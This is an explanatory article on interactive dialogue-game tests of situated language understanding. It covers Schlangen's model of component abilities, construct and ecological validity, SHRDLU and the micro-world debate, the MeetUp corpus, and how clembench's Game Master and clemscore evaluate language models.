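# Interactive tests of situated language understanding: design, interpretation and transfer to open environments

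## What situated language understanding is and why it needs interactive tests

Situated language understanding is the ability to understand language in an ongoing situation that includes objects, actions, a partner and a goal. People rely on it when they cook together or ask a colleague to pass a screwdriver. An interactive test of this ability puts the system being tested, called the agent, in such a situation, where it observes, speaks and acts over several turns. Programs that converse about a shared scene date from around 1970. Interest in testing them has grown again since large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, became able to take a role in a conversation given only written instructions.

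Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, illustrates situated language understanding with an invented scene. A person is assembling flat-packed furniture with a household robot and sends the robot to fetch the box cutter from the drawer in the other room. The robot calls back to ask which drawer, since the cutter is not in the one with the tools. Later the person looks at a screw and silently wonders whether it is the right type, and the robot says "no, the other one". The person asks, "can you pass me the torx?" The robot hands over a tool and asks whether it is a torx.

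Almost every line of this scene depends on something outside the words. "The drawer in the other room" refers to an object in the house, and the robot shows that it has understood by going there. When it asks about the drawer, it shows that it has partly understood and requests the missing information. "No, the other one" has no verb, and it answers a thought that the person never spoke. "Can you pass me the torx?" is worded as a question about ability but is a request. After the last exchange, the person would expect the robot to know the word "torx".

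Much of the difficulty of situated language understanding comes from the partner. *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (Schlangen, 2023) describes face-to-face interaction as a "direct, purposeful encounter of free and independent, but similar agents". Because the partners are free, neither can force the other to understand as intended. Because they are independent, they bring different histories and can both act at the same moment. They are similar enough to assume a good deal of shared knowledge, but they find out how much only by talking. They therefore need conversational grounding, the process by which partners establish that they have understood each other. Each also has to guess what the other wants. If someone offers coffee and hears "It's late", the reply could mean yes or no, depending on whether the other person wants to stay awake.

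Standard written tests require something else. In one item that Schlangen reproduces, the agent reads a short passage about Barq's, a root beer bottled by the Coca-Cola Company, and must say whether it is a Pepsi product. The reference answer is "No". The agent cannot consult anyone and has nothing to do after answering. The passage never mentions Pepsi, so the item also requires some knowledge of the soft drinks business. Deborah Raji and colleagues complained in 2021 that tests of this kind fail to distinguish language ability from the recall of facts.

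*Situated Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023), a talk from February 2023, compared a language model that scored 91.2 on SuperGLUE, a collection of written language tasks, with Amazon's Alexa. Asked whether the lights upstairs were off, Alexa replied that there was no group called "the lights upstairs", only one called "upstairs lights". Because these were different systems, the comparison illustrates a gap between written test performance and everyday language use but doesn't measure it. A person who did well on SuperGLUE would have no trouble with the question about the lights. Written exams work fairly well for people because they already use language all day, but a program lacks that background.

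### Why recorded conversations are not enough

If agents were tested on a dataset of recorded scenes like the one with the robot, each recording would capture only one of many sensible conversations. Suppose that in one recording the helper asks "which drawer?" and the person answers "the one under the window". An agent that goes straight to the right drawer and returns with the cutter has done at least as well as the recorded helper, but scoring it against the recording would count it as wrong. Another agent might sensibly ask whether the cutter has a yellow handle, but the recording contains no reply to that question. With five sensible moves at each turn, six turns allow 5⁶ = 15,625 different conversations, of which the recording is one.

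Schlangen expresses the difference in symbols. Let C be the context, Θ the agent's lasting knowledge (in a language model, its trained weights) and f the process of understanding. A written test item has the form f(C, Θ) = ŷ, where ŷ is an answer from a fixed set. Each item is independent of the one before. Situated understanding has the form f(C, Θ) = (C′, Θ′). It produces a new context and sometimes new lasting knowledge, such as the meaning of "torx", and both feed into the next step. The maker of a dataset has to write down every C in advance, but in situated understanding, C depends on what the agent has just done from the second turn onwards.

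The steps can also be much shorter than a turn. In a recorded assembly task from the same talk, an instructor asks for the piece with the stripes and half a second later adds that it is the black one. The follower is already reaching by then, first for a wrong piece and then for the right one.

A simulator solves part of the problem. TEACh, a set of household tasks from 2022, includes recorded dialogues in which one player instructs another. The simulator carries out the actions that an agent predicts from the dialogue, and the test checks whether the objects end up in the required state. Schlangen notes that this partly frees the agent from copying the recorded actions. But the dialogue is still fixed, so the agent can't get an answer to a new question.

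### Dialogue games and what makes a test valid

The alternative is to let the agent take part. Schlangen proposes the dialogue game, a constructed activity with a start, an end and a goal that players reach mainly by using language. The definition is broad enough to cover booking a train ticket.

The party game Taboo is a simple case. One player describes a target word without using it or certain related words, and the other player guesses. In an example from Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, the target is "ugly", and the forbidden words are "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The describer offers something that is not pleasing to the eye, and the guesser tries "eyesore". The describer then explains that the word is more about a quality than a nuisance, and the guesser finds it. That second clue makes sense only as a reply to "eyesore".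 The test needs no model clue for comparison either, because any wording will do if it keeps to the rules and the partner arrives at the word. (The rules do have to settle whether "pleasing" is too close to "displeasing".)

Whether success at Taboo shows understanding is a question of validity, a notion that Schlangen takes from experimental psychology. Psychologists call an ability that can't be observed directly, such as understanding, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. A game can fall short if it also tests other abilities. Wordle, in which a player works out a hidden word from feedback on earlier guesses, also requires spelling and a methodical search. Schlangen and colleagues report human scores on clembench, a software collection of dialogue games. People averaged 100 on a game of identifying things from descriptions but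 only 72 on Wordle, and the lower score may reflect those other demands rather than poorer understanding of language.

*Ecological validity* is how closely a test resembles the situations in which people normally use the ability being tested. For a household robot, helping someone build a shelf has more ecological validity than the root beer question. A written exam is fairly close to what a student who hopes to enter a university will do there.

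*Convergent validity* is agreement between different tests that claim to measure the same construct. If two games both test whether players can clear up misunderstandings, agents that do well at one should do well at the other. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) examines similar correlations across eight openly available models. It compares their scores on dialogue games and large question-answering tests with their scores on tests of single mental abilities. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both the games and the question-answering tests. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games, as one would expect if games require an agent to keep track of a conversation and a partner. This support is weak because eight models give only a rough correlation and larger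 models tend to do better at most things. The researchers themselves call the finding about social skills speculative because they lacked ability tests designed for language models.

### Reference answers, votes and games

Schlangen and colleagues compare dialogue games with the two established ways of evaluating language models. In the older one, every model receives the same prepared questions, and a program compares its output with fixed reference answers. The designer controls exactly what the test covers, knows the cost beforehand and can repeat the test at will. However, the test allows little interaction, since it usually ends after a single reply. Stored questions can also end up in training data and inflate the scores.

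User preference votes come from sites such as LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors ask for help with whatever they want, the site sends the request to several models, and the visitor votes for the response they like best. Ecological validity is higher because people bring real requests for their own purposes, and they can continue the conversation. But the designer doesn't control what people ask and has little control over who takes part. Later runs don't repeat the same tasks, and the ranking becomes stable only as votes accumulate. Visitors may also prefer a response that didn't accomplish the task.

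In a dialogue game, the designer fixes the rules and the instances but leaves the turns open. An instance is one concrete problem, such as getting another player to guess the word "ugly". Models can play all the roles, which keeps the cost predictable and makes the test easy to run again. But the test leaves out the user's own purpose, because no player has a reason of their own to get "ugly" guessed. If no person plays, the score also doesn't show how the agent would cope with one.

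Some evidence suggests that games can reveal differences between models that question-answering tests miss. Momentè and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models of similar size, scored similarly on two large question-answering tests but performed very differently on several games. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the finding still matters for what it shows about the tests. However, a game can separate models for the wrong reason, such as one of them repeatedly breaking the required format. The researchers reduced that risk by including only models that averaged above 70% on an instruction-following test.

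### SHRDLU and the paper plane

The idea of testing language inside a small constructed situation is older than these models, and so is the main objection to it. Around 1970, Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about toy blocks on a simulated table and moved them with a simulated arm. He published the full account in 1972. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) explains why he chose this setting. Language use draws on everything a speaker knows, so nobody can study it in isolation or give a program all that knowledge. Winograd therefore picked "a tiny bit of the world to talk about" and equipped the program to deal with it in depth.

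SHRDLU was impressive within that world. When it was told to grasp "the pyramid" and there were three, it replied that it did not understand which one was meant. It answered the bare question "why?" and treated "will you please stack up both of the red blocks" as a request. When Winograd defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU could build one. This sample dialogue, from half a century earlier, has most of the features of the scene with the household robot: reference to objects in the scene, a request for clarification, fragments, an indirect request and a newly taught word. It has no counterpart to the robot's answer to an unspoken thought, because SHRDLU responds only to what the user types. Critics soon argued that such a performance did not amount to understanding.

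Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, supplied the theory behind such settings. They called a simplified model a "micro-world" and admitted that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. They defended its use with the example of an engineer who analyses a machine as if it had no friction and perfectly rigid parts. When the calculation gives an absurd result, infinite resistance at one frequency, the engineer recognises the sign of a resonance and moves to a slightly richer model. The first model is useful, though false, because the engineer knows where it misleads. Minsky and Papert hoped to build many micro-worlds and eventually connect them.

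The philosopher John Haugeland rejected the comparison with physics in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). A frictionless wheel is a good approximation of a real one because the differences are small and physicists can use theory to locate them. The blocks world, in the passage Schlangen quotes, "approximates" a playroom only "as a paper plane approximates a duck". Haugeland argued that SHRDLU performed so smoothly because nothing in its world called for understanding. The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) recounts his accompanying thought experiment, in which someone offers SHRDLU a squirtgun for a big red block. SHRDLU's vocabulary lacks the word "trade", and each attempt to define it introduces another unknown word, first "free", then "act", then "people". A child would answer with a counter-offer, which requires some idea of what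 a second squirtgun is worth to someone who already has one. In Winograd's sample dialogue, SHRDLU does record that the blue pyramid belongs to the user and can later list the user's things, but owning a pyramid has no consequences because no one in that world wants one.

Winograd had already conceded part of this, naming as a basic shortcoming that the program had hardly any model of the person it was talking to. Suppose someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" is the table, but if the request was for furniture polish, "it" is the bottle. Grammar does not settle which one broke, so a listener has to work out what the speaker is trying to do. Haugeland credited Winograd with discovering that the world does not divide into independent fragments.

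Language models have changed one side of this dispute. The Universe of Discourse describes a chat in which Claude, Anthropic's model, was asked to imagine a blocks world and then given the squirtgun offer. Claude pointed out that neither party could hand anything over and proposed simply adding a red block to the table. When pressed, it accepted the deal and joked about using the squirtgun to threaten uncooperative pyramids. Vocabulary was plainly no longer a problem. However, this was a single informal chat with no simulated blocks and no goal to reach, and Haugeland's example had been in print for four decades, so Claude may have seen it in training. The exchange partly answers the complaint about SHRDLU's narrow knowledge, but not the complaint about the blocks world as a test, because an agent can pass a narrow game without having broad knowledge or without using most of what it has.

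Test designers therefore have to balance realism against ease of interpretation. The household robot scene contains many real difficulties, but as Schlangen observes, it would make a poor measuring instrument. A robot that comes back without the box cutter may have misunderstood the request, failed to recognise the drawer or dropped the cutter on the way. Limiting the test to typed messages, a few objects and fixed rules removes such explanations one at a time, which makes a failure easier to interpret. But each simplification may also remove something the agent would have had to understand, making a pass weaker evidence of understanding. Schlangen responds by connecting every design choice to a model of the component abilities, so that a designer can see which difficulties a simplification removes.

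## Choosing the ability to test and designing a game that demands it

A designer has to decide which abilities there are before connecting a game to them. Schlangen starts from four questions from psychology. In *Measurement Schmeasurement*, Flake and Fried (2020) ask researchers to state what construct they want to measure, why and how they chose their measure, what exactly the measure consists of, and how they turned the results into numbers. The last step allows many choices. A researcher with a ten-item questionnaire can compute 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different total scores, depending on which items they add up. The designer of a dialogue game has similar freedom, for example to deduct points for extra turns or to leave out episodes in which a player broke the rules.

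Two further questions on Flake and Fried's list ask whether the researcher modified an existing measure or made one up on the fly. Schlangen sets them aside as matters of pre-registration, the practice of publishing a study plan in advance. They still seem relevant, since many dialogue games are new measures. Flake and Fried want researchers who use a new measure to describe any evidence of its validity and to say so if they have none. They also warn that answering every question doesn't make a conclusion valid, though it gives other people what they need to check it.

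Schlangen uses the model of component abilities to answer the question about the construct, and a catalogue of game designs to answer the questions about the measure.

### What the agent must know and do

The model contains five bodies of knowledge and four processes that update that knowledge and connect it to the current place, time and partner. Schlangen calls each body of knowledge a "model", so "language model" in the table means knowledge of a language such as English, not an AI system.

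| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Which forms express which meanings and intentions | "Can you pass me the torx?" is usually a request |
| World model | General facts, concepts and routines | If a coat won't go into a suitcase "because it was too small", "it" is the suitcase |
| Situation model | The present scene, or a scene that someone reports | "Put the poster up on the wall" suggests using the tape that is lying nearby |
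| Discourse model | What the partners have said and how it fits together | When "No, he's busy" answers a question about John, "he" is John and being busy is the reason |
| Agent model | What each partner believes, wants and intends | Working out whether "It's late" accepts or declines a coffee |
| Incremental processing | Updating one's understanding while the partner is still acting | A helper reaches for a piece before the instructor has finished describing it |
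| Conversational grounding | Establishing that the partners have understood each other | A listener nods, says "uh-huh" or asks which drawer |
| Incremental learning | Keeping what the interaction has taught | Two players go on calling a shape "the ballerina" once both have accepted the name |
| Multimodal grounding | Linking words to things in view, and interpreting gestures and faces | A listener follows a pointing finger to find "this one" |

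These parts depend on one another. A listener who processes only complete turns can't say "uh-huh" in the middle of one, and so loses a tool for conversational grounding. Clearing up a misunderstanding can teach someone a new word. A game that tests one ability will therefore usually draw on others.

Schlangen claims that a successful agent will turn out to contain something like these representations, not that engineers should build one out of nine components. Later evidence could refute this claim. *Understanding Understanding In General, and in Large Language Models* (Schlangen, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives two kinds of argument that can support a particular division of understanding into parts. One is that the division explains more than a theory without it. The other is a dissociation, a case in which one part is present and another is missing. An example would be an agent that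 describes pictures perfectly but never notices that its partner is looking at a different picture.

The model also helps find gaps in existing tests. In Visual Dialog, a task from 2017, one player asks questions about an image and the other answers them. The answerer needs multimodal grounding and a little memory of earlier questions. But Schlangen points out that the fixed roles remove any need to model the partner or check that both have understood, and that the players never act at the same moment because they type in strict turns. Schlangen (2019), in *Grounded Agreement Games*, adds that the people who produced the original dialogues found the images so easy to recognise that no miscommunication arose. A system trained on those dialogues therefore can't learn from them how people repair miscommunication.

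### Design choices and the abilities they call on

Schlangen sorts design choices into three areas: the environment (the objects and what players can do to them), the setting (how players can interact) and the game (its goal and rules).

Players can build their situation model by looking if the objects are visible, but have to rely on knowledge they already share if the objects are absent. Two people booking a train ticket to Frankfurt, for instance, may need to establish which of the two German cities of that name they mean. Unfamiliar objects have no ready-made names, so players must work harder at conversational grounding. One good look is enough for a static scene, but players have to keep updating their picture of a scene that keeps changing. Replacing real objects with simulated ones mainly gives the tester more control.

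Typing instead of speaking reduces the need for incremental processing, because each message arrives all at once and the partner can't react halfway through. It also removes tone of voice. Many designers accept these losses because computers store and process text more easily than speech. Hiding the players from each other makes a test less like ordinary conversation, but it can help the tester, because players who can't nod or point have to put more into words, which the transcript records.

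When players know they are looking at the same scene, each can assume that the other sees roughly the same things. With separate views they have to establish this by talking, which places greater demands on the agent model and on conversational grounding. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested vision-language models on dialogues between two people whose maps differed in places. A landmark on both maps could become common ground only if the players established in conversation that they meant the same thing. Some of the models, most clearly Qwen3-VL-8B, treated this potential common ground as already established. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) warns that grounding can also fail unnoticed between the players themselves when both carry on as if they agreed. It recommends comparing games by who has access to what, rather than by their subject. By that standard, a map game and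 a block-building game may have more in common than two map games do.

Repeated rounds let players learn from each other and develop private conventions, provided they know they have the same partner each time. Fixed roles, such as instructor and follower, spare them from deciding who does what, while players with equal roles have to coordinate, at least in principle. Schlangen also distinguishes a *cooperative* player, who does their best to understand and answer requests, from a *collaborative* one, who shares the goal and volunteers help. A visible score can change behaviour too, since players who know that speed counts may become careless.

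The goal matters too, and Schlangen lists six common types of goal. In a *reference game*, one player identifies an object that another describes, which mainly calls for multimodal grounding. *Information games* involve asking for and giving information, as in buying a ticket, and draw on the world model, the situation model or both. In *construction games*, players arrange objects and must coordinate their actions closely. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026) presents a demanding version, in which three directors each know part of a plan and must jointly instruct one builder.

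*Navigation games* focus on spatial language and the layout of a scene. *Negotiation games* make players consider what the other wants. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 games, including Deal or No Deal, in which players divide a set of items without knowing how much the other values each one. *Teaching games* make learning the goal. Many games mix these types. TEACh combines navigation with unequal access to information, because the instructor can see everything, while the follower sees only part of the scene and may ask questions.

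### A reference game with unfamiliar shapes

Psychologists have used reference games since at least the 1960s, and small design decisions greatly affect what these games test. Suppose two players see the same three abstract shapes in different orders. The describer knows which shape is the target and types one description. The guesser picks a shape, and the game ends. To succeed, the describer has to put an odd outline into words, and the guesser has to match those words to an outline. This tests multimodal grounding and knowledge of the language, but involves almost no conversational grounding because the guesser can't reply. Random guessing also succeeds a third of the time.

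To test whether an agent asks for clarification when it needs to, the designer has to let the guesser ask questions and make sure some of the describer's first messages are ambiguous. For example, "the one that looks like someone kneeling" should fit two of the three shapes. The designer may have to script these messages, because a good describer would avoid the ambiguity. Other instances should start with a description that fits only one shape, so that an agent that asks every time doesn't look competent.

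The scoring also has to make asking worthwhile. Suppose a correct pick earns one point, a wrong pick earns nothing, and asking a question loses *c* points but reveals the correct pick. With two equally likely candidates, asking earns 1 − *c* and guessing earns ½ on average. If *c* is 0.6, a sensible player guesses, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it doesn't know how to ask. Deducting *w* points for a wrong pick lowers the average score from guessing to ½ − *w*/2, so asking is better as long as *c* is less than ½ + *w*/2.

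Designers can also draw out clarification by changing how the game ends. In what Schlangen calls an agreement game, play stops only when one player proposes an answer and the other explicitly accepts it. In MatchIt, two people have to decide whether they are looking at the same photograph. In one game, one player reported a white kitchen and the other a bathroom. The first player could have declared the pictures different, but noticed something like a big bath and asked whether the other room was all white. The second player eventually conceded that it wasn't a bathroom. Overlapping views would give players a further reason to talk. In OneCommon, players see partly different sections of a scene and have to work out which objects they have in common.

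To test learned shorthand, the agent now describes the shapes, and the same pair plays several rounds with the same set. In the first round the agent might write "looks like someone kneeling with one arm stretched out to the left". By the fourth, "the kneeler" should be enough. The shapes have to be unfamiliar, because a familiar object such as a lamp already has a short name that both players know. The agent also needs access to the earlier rounds, which it loses if the program starts a new chat for each one.

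Shorter descriptions alone would be weak evidence, since an agent might simply become terse. The designer can check this by bringing in a new partner after the last round. The shorthand "the kneeler" means little to a newcomer, so an agent that tracks what each partner knows should return to a fuller description. If it doesn't, it may have learned the shorthand without learning which partners understand it.

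### How MeetUp players avoided collaborating

*MeetUp! A Corpus of Joint Activity Dialogues in a Visual Environment* (Ilinykh, Zarrieß and Schlangen, 2019) describes a game in which two players move separately through ten connected rooms, each shown as a photograph. They have to end up in the same room, which must be of a given type, such as a kitchen. Neither can see where the other is, so they have to describe what they see. The designers gave the players equal roles and made four of the ten rooms the target type, so that saying "I'm in a kitchen" wouldn't be enough to show that both players were in the same room.

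In some respects the game worked as planned. Of 430 completed dialogues, 87% ended in success. In another 10%, the players finished in different rooms of the right type, a confusion that the repeated room types made possible. Players also discussed what words meant, as when one asked, "Are you saying a utility room is like a laundry room?"

The game was less successful at eliciting collaboration. Schlangen later reported that one player would frequently stop moving and only answer the other's questions, so the equal roles reverted to something like a questioner and an answerer. This makes sense, because two people who both wander around a building looking for each other can easily keep missing each other. The rules allowed collaboration, but players received a bonus for meeting however they divided the work, so they could reach the goal without collaborating much.

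On average, the more talkative MeetUp player produced 2.4 times as many words as the other, compared with 2.8 times in MapTask, an older set of dialogues with an assigned instructor and follower. Measured in turns, MeetUp was more lopsided, at 1.7 against 1.3. These ratios don't show who stood still, and Schlangen doesn't report how often that happened. But they suggest that giving both players the same permissions did little to make them participate equally. A designer who wanted both to contribute might add locked doors that each player can open only for the other, then read some transcripts to see whether players had found a new way around the requirement.

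### From simple games to complex ones

Schlangen also uses the design choices to rank games by complexity. Spoken games rank above typed ones, changing scenes above static ones, and repeated rounds above single games. Equal roles rank above divided roles, free conversation above a fixed set of utterances, and collaboration above cooperation. Among goal types, instruction-following games rank above information games, which rank above reference games.

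The result is a *partial* order, which ranks some pairs of games but not others. Adding speech to a typed reference game with a static scene makes it more complex, and so does letting the scene change, but the order doesn't rank the two resulting games against each other. Only a game with both features ranks above each of them.

Schlangen sees this as a route for development, in which researchers would begin with a simple game, increase the variety of its objects and then remove one restriction after another until they approach something like the household robot. This order of games also helps researchers compare agents. If two agents do equally well at one game, the one that does better at a more complex game ranks higher.

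MeetUp is hard to place in this order. Its rules give the players equal roles, but players who split the work are in effect playing a simpler game that ranks lower. An agent's high score could come from playing that simpler game.

Complexity also doesn't reliably predict which games agents play badly. Hakimov and colleagues had nine language models play their 14 games in 30 languages and sorted the games into five groups by the main ability each is supposed to test. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and combined following the rules with playing well. The average was 71.5 for reference games and 48.0 for games of strategy and negotiation, which fits Schlangen's order. But the lowest average, 39.1, came from the games of vocabulary and world knowledge (Taboo, Codenames and Wordle), even though Wordle hardly involves a partner. This isn't a clean test of the order, because the groups differ in many ways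 at once and weak knowledge of a language may lower scores more in word games than in others.

### When players succeed by another route

The claim that a game tests a particular ability is a hypothesis, and even careful designers can get it wrong. Schlangen and colleagues list several abilities that Taboo challenges, including describing a concept under restrictions and combining repeated clues. But a guesser who finds the word after one clue has not combined any. The describer might also have repeated a dictionary definition from its training data. The abilities a success demonstrates therefore depend on how the episode went.

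Researchers don't always agree on what a game tests, either. Hakimov and colleagues group MatchIt with GuessWhat, in which a player finds a target by asking yes-or-no questions, because both involve keeping track of a conversation. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) classes MatchIt as visual and spatial and GuessWhat as verbal. Both groupings are reasonable, but they would lead to different conclusions about an agent that did well at only one of the games.

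Momentè and colleagues also tested whether games share abilities by checking whether practice at one helps with another. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on successful transcripts of 15 roles from nine games. Each copy then played every role, with a larger model as its partner where the game needed one. In the image game, one player tells another how to redraw a grid of characters. Training for the instructing role raised the score for describing grids in a reference game by 20 points out of 100, but training to describe grids in the reference game lowered the score for the instructing role by 13 points. Training on either of the two Taboo roles lowered the score on the other by 12 or 13 points.

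If both games measured a single ability to describe grids, practice at either should have helped with both. The image game may teach something broader, since it requires a series of accurate instructions. But training can damage a model's existing skills, so a drop in score doesn't prove that two games have nothing in common. The researchers call their work exploratory. They used one small model and set aside only 20 test transcripts per role, so a 20-point gain may amount to about four games.

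Recent work on agents that use software or robots has the same problem. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of 64 benchmarks, points out that a task may require an ability even though the overall result doesn't show how well the agent used it. *OmniaBench* (2026) labels each task with one or more of ten abilities and counts the result towards the score for each of them. If a task is labelled for both collaboration and safety, an agent that asks all the right questions but then takes a forbidden action gets a lower score for both, although its collaboration was fine.

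One remedy is to change one aspect of a task and measure the effect on performance. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) starts from a list of the components an agent needs and alters tasks to measure each one separately. In the reference game, this could mean varying only whether the first description is ambiguous, while keeping the same shapes and partner. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) instead starts from agents' failures and derives its ranking of abilities from them. This helps avoid a theory that overlooks a common weakness, but the ranking depends on which tasks and agents the researchers studied.

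Designers can also test the ability more directly. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures how well partners grasp the situation, how much they learn, how efficiently they communicate and what they do to establish understanding. A game in Schlangen's slides tests the agent model by interrupting the conversation. One player shares items from a list with the other, and the program running the game asks the first player privately what the second now knows. A correct answer is better evidence that the player keeps track of its partner than a successful ending alone. But it doesn't show that the player uses this knowledge to decide what to say next, because the player could find the answer by rereading its own messages.

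## Turning a game into an automatic, repeatable test

To question one player privately about what the other knows, a tester needs a program that can interrupt the conversation, ask the question and check the reply. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) describes such a program, called the Game Master. It prompts the players, checks their moves against the rules, passes messages between them and keeps track of the state of the game. Because no person has to take part, a tester can give the same game instances to dozens of models and score them the same way. The first version of clembench had five games and nine models. More than three years of results since then show how much an automatic score depends on small decisions about rules and arithmetic.

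### One episode of Taboo

An *episode* is one play-through of one instance. In an episode that Schlangen and colleagues reproduce, the open model Llama-3.3-70B plays both the describer and the guesser. Having copies of one model fill all the roles is called *self-play*. The roles run as separate conversations, so the guesser never sees the describer's instructions.

The instance consists of the target word "winter" and the forbidden words "cold", "snow" and "season". The Game Master inserts these words into a fixed template and sends the result to the describer. Under the template's rules, the describer must begin every reply with the label "CLUE" and must not use the target word, any part or variant of it, or a forbidden word. The guesser has three tries. The template ends with a reminder to be brief because time is short.

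The describer writes the label and then "Time of year with shortest days and lowest temperatures". The Game Master checks that the label is present and that the clue contains no forbidden word. "Lowest temperatures" passes, although it means much the same as "cold", because the rule only covers words. The Game Master then opens the guesser's conversation with a second template, which explains the task and gives the clue but not the target or the forbidden words. The guesser has to reply with the label "GUESS" and a single word. It answers "Winter", the Game Master finds that this matches the target, and the episode ends in success.

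After a wrong guess, the Game Master reports the guess to the describer and asks for another clue. A third wrong guess loses the game. An episode can also end because a player breaks the rules. In one transcript from 2023, the target was "Israel" and the describer left out the label, so the Game Master aborted the episode. Aborted episodes are counted as not completed, not as lost. The Game Master also aborts the episode if the describer uses a forbidden word, even though this is a loss under the rules in the prompt.

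Games differ in how strictly they enforce their rules. In Wordle, the Game Master asks again up to twice when a player gives a word of the wrong length. In the game about private and shared information, a wrong label on an answer to the partner ends the episode immediately.

### Scoring the play

For every game, a program computes a quality score from 0 to 100 from the record of the episode. In Taboo the score is 100/*n*, where *n* is the number of guesses the pair needed. A correct first guess scores 100, a second 50 and a third about 33, so the formula strongly favours immediate success. A loss scores 0. A pair that always succeeds on the second guess averages 50, and so does a pair that succeeds on the first guess half the time and otherwise loses. Only the first pair ever recovers from a bad clue, so a tester who cares about recovery would have to look at the individual turns.

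In the drawing game, the image game mentioned earlier, one player tells a partner how to redraw a five-by-five target grid with letters in some cells. The partner's copy starts out empty. The quality score is F1, which combines *precision* (P), the share of the partner's filled cells that match the target, and *recall* (R), the share of the target's filled cells that the partner has reproduced. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), multiplied by 100. If the target has ten filled cells and the partner fills eight, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and the pair scores 67.

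Counting the cells that match would be too generous, because a partner who did nothing would match the 15 empty cells and get 60%. F1 gives that partner zero, but it would give 57 to a partner who filled all 25 cells (precision 0.4, recall 1). A middling F1 score at this game therefore doesn't prove that the players communicated.

In the private/shared game, the Game Master interrupts the conversation with private questions. In one version, the agent plays a customer who has five facts to give a travel agent, such as the destination and the class of travel. The Game Master plays the travel agent. Before its first question in that role and after each answer, it asks the customer whether the travel agent already knows each of the five facts. This produces 6 × 5 = 30 yes-or-no answers. The private questions do not stay in the conversation, so the agent can't consult its earlier replies to them.

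Over a whole episode, "yes" is correct half the time and "no" the other half, so an agent that always answers "no" gets 50% right without keeping track of anything. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If pₒ is the proportion of correct answers and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, then κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ). Here pₑ is ½, so κ = 2pₒ − 1. The agent that always answers "no" gets 0, and one with 27 correct answers out of 30 gets 0.8. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, averaged a κ of 0.82 in the travel version. Its usual mistake was to treat something it had just revealed as still private. In a more abstract version, it gave its partner the number for "d", 4333, and then answered that the partner did not know it.

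The game's quality score is the harmonic mean of κ and slot accuracy (*a*), the share of the partner's questions that the agent answered with the right fact. The formula is 2*a*κ/(*a* + κ), with a negative κ counted as zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. In the abstract version, the older GPT-3 gave every fact correctly in the episodes it completed, but its κ was about zero, so its quality score was 0.6 out of 100. An ordinary average would have been about 50. The low score seems right for a game about tracking a partner's knowledge, since reading facts off a list is easier than tracking what the partner knows.

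### From seven games to one number

Chalamalasetti and colleagues count three variants of Wordle as separate games. The first is the ordinary game. The second adds a clue to the word's meaning, and the third also adds a critic, another player who comments on each guess before it counts. With the other four games this makes seven. The table shows how GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 did in self-play in 2023. (A few figures in the running text of the original paper differ slightly from its results table, which is the source here.)

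| Game | GPT-4 completed (%) | GPT-4 quality | GPT-3.5 completed (%) | GPT-3.5 quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 94.92 | 76.19 | 69.49 | 71.95 |
| Wordle | 100 | 3.67 | 100 | 0 |
| Wordle with clue | 100 | 49.67 | 93.33 | 28.57 |
| Wordle with clue and critic | 100 | 49.11 | 76.67 | 13.19 |
| Drawing | 77.5 | 89.06 | 97.5 | 60.28 |
| Reference | 100 | 75 | 100 | 55 |
| Private/shared | 100 | 90.79 | 64 | 72.83 |
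| Average | 96.06 | 61.93 | 85.86 | 43.12 |

The overall score, or *clemscore*, is the average completion rate multiplied by the average quality. For GPT-4 this is 0.9606 × 61.93, or about 59.5, and for GPT-3.5 it is 0.8586 × 43.12, or about 37.0.

A model's overall score depends heavily on which games are averaged. Wordle supplies three of the seven rows, and GPT-4 did worst on those three. If the variants shared a single row, GPT-4's average quality would be 73.0 and its overall score 69.0, with no change in how it played. Flake and Fried warn about this freedom to choose what goes into a score. A tester can deal with it by publishing the scores for each game, as Chalamalasetti and colleagues did.

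A game in which an agent completes no episodes has no quality score, so it is left out of the agent's average quality. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 scored 37.1 overall, practically level with GPT-3.5, although it completed none of its 40 drawing episodes. That failure reduced its average completion rate to 74.8%, but its average quality of 49.6 covers only the other six games. Had it completed a single drawing episode with a quality of zero, its overall score would have dropped by about five points. An agent that never completes a game can therefore score higher than one that occasionally completes it but plays badly. Counting the missing quality as zero would avoid this, but it would assume that the agent has no ability at the game when its ability is unknown.

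### Why completion and quality need separate reports

In the drawing game, the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. GPT-3.5 completed 97.5% of its episodes with an average quality of 60.3, while GPT-4 completed 77.5% with an average of 89.1. Someone who needs output that another program can read might prefer GPT-3.5, but GPT-4's pair of players reproduced the pictures better. GPT-4 still leads by 69 to 59 when uncompleted episodes count as zero.

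Quality alone can mislead because it covers only completed episodes. In 2023, Vicuna-13B, a small open model, scored a perfect 100 at Taboo but completed only three of 59 episodes. A high completion rate can also mislead. GPT-3.5 completed every episode of plain Wordle but won none, and it almost always guessed "hello" and then "world", whatever the feedback.

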